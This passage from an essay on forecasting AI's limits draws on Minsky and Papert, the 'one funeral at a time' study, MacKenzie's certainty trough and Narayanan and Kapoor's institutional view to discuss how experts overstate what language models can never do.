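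Minsky and Papert stated which networks their proofs covered and labelled their view of other networks a hunch. The hunch was wrong, but the theorems still hold. The confusion between the two came mostly from other people. Anyone arguing that a theorem about transformers sets a limit on AI could likewise separate what the theorem proves from what they suspect.

### Funerals and distance

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), using 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist died, collaborators published less in that scientist's field, while outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and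 their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the scientists had been able to block rivals through journals or grants, so outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice before the deaths.

NLP's methods changed within about five years, while nearly all of its leading figures were still alive and arguing, so the change didn't depend on their deaths. One likely reason is that the newcomers worked at companies with their own money and computers and didn't need the field's approval. This is a guess, and a study of biologists can't confirm it.

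In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people most confident in the accuracy figures were committed to the programme but not involved in producing the evidence. Those who built and tested the systems knew a lot about what could go wrong with the figures, and opponents of the missiles also doubted the figures. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt between these two groups the certainty trough.

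MacKenzie's pattern fits some of what happened with language models. Bender and Koller hedged their claims about code and translation, but other people dropped the hedges when they repeated the argument. An OpenAI vice-president made the 2025 claim about ten solved Erdős problems, and the mathematician who kept the list corrected it. But LeCun and Kambhampati, who are as close to the research as anyone, both made sweeping claims about what autoregressive models could never do. MacKenzie was describing confidence in figures about an existing machine, and being close to one machine may do less to prevent overconfidence about the next.

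### Limits outside the model

Some critics now look for the limit in how quickly people and organisations change, rather than in the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor became known for exposing exaggerated claims about AI in their newsletter and book, *AI Snake Oil*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly than models do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

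This position can be tested, although another theorem or a perfect score on ARC would not count against it. If hospitals, courts and large companies reorganised themselves around each new generation of models within a year or so, the three would be wrong about what sets the pace. Slow adoption would be harder to interpret. A hospital might delay adoption because its rules are out of date or because the model still gives made-up drug doses, and only the first is an institutional limit.
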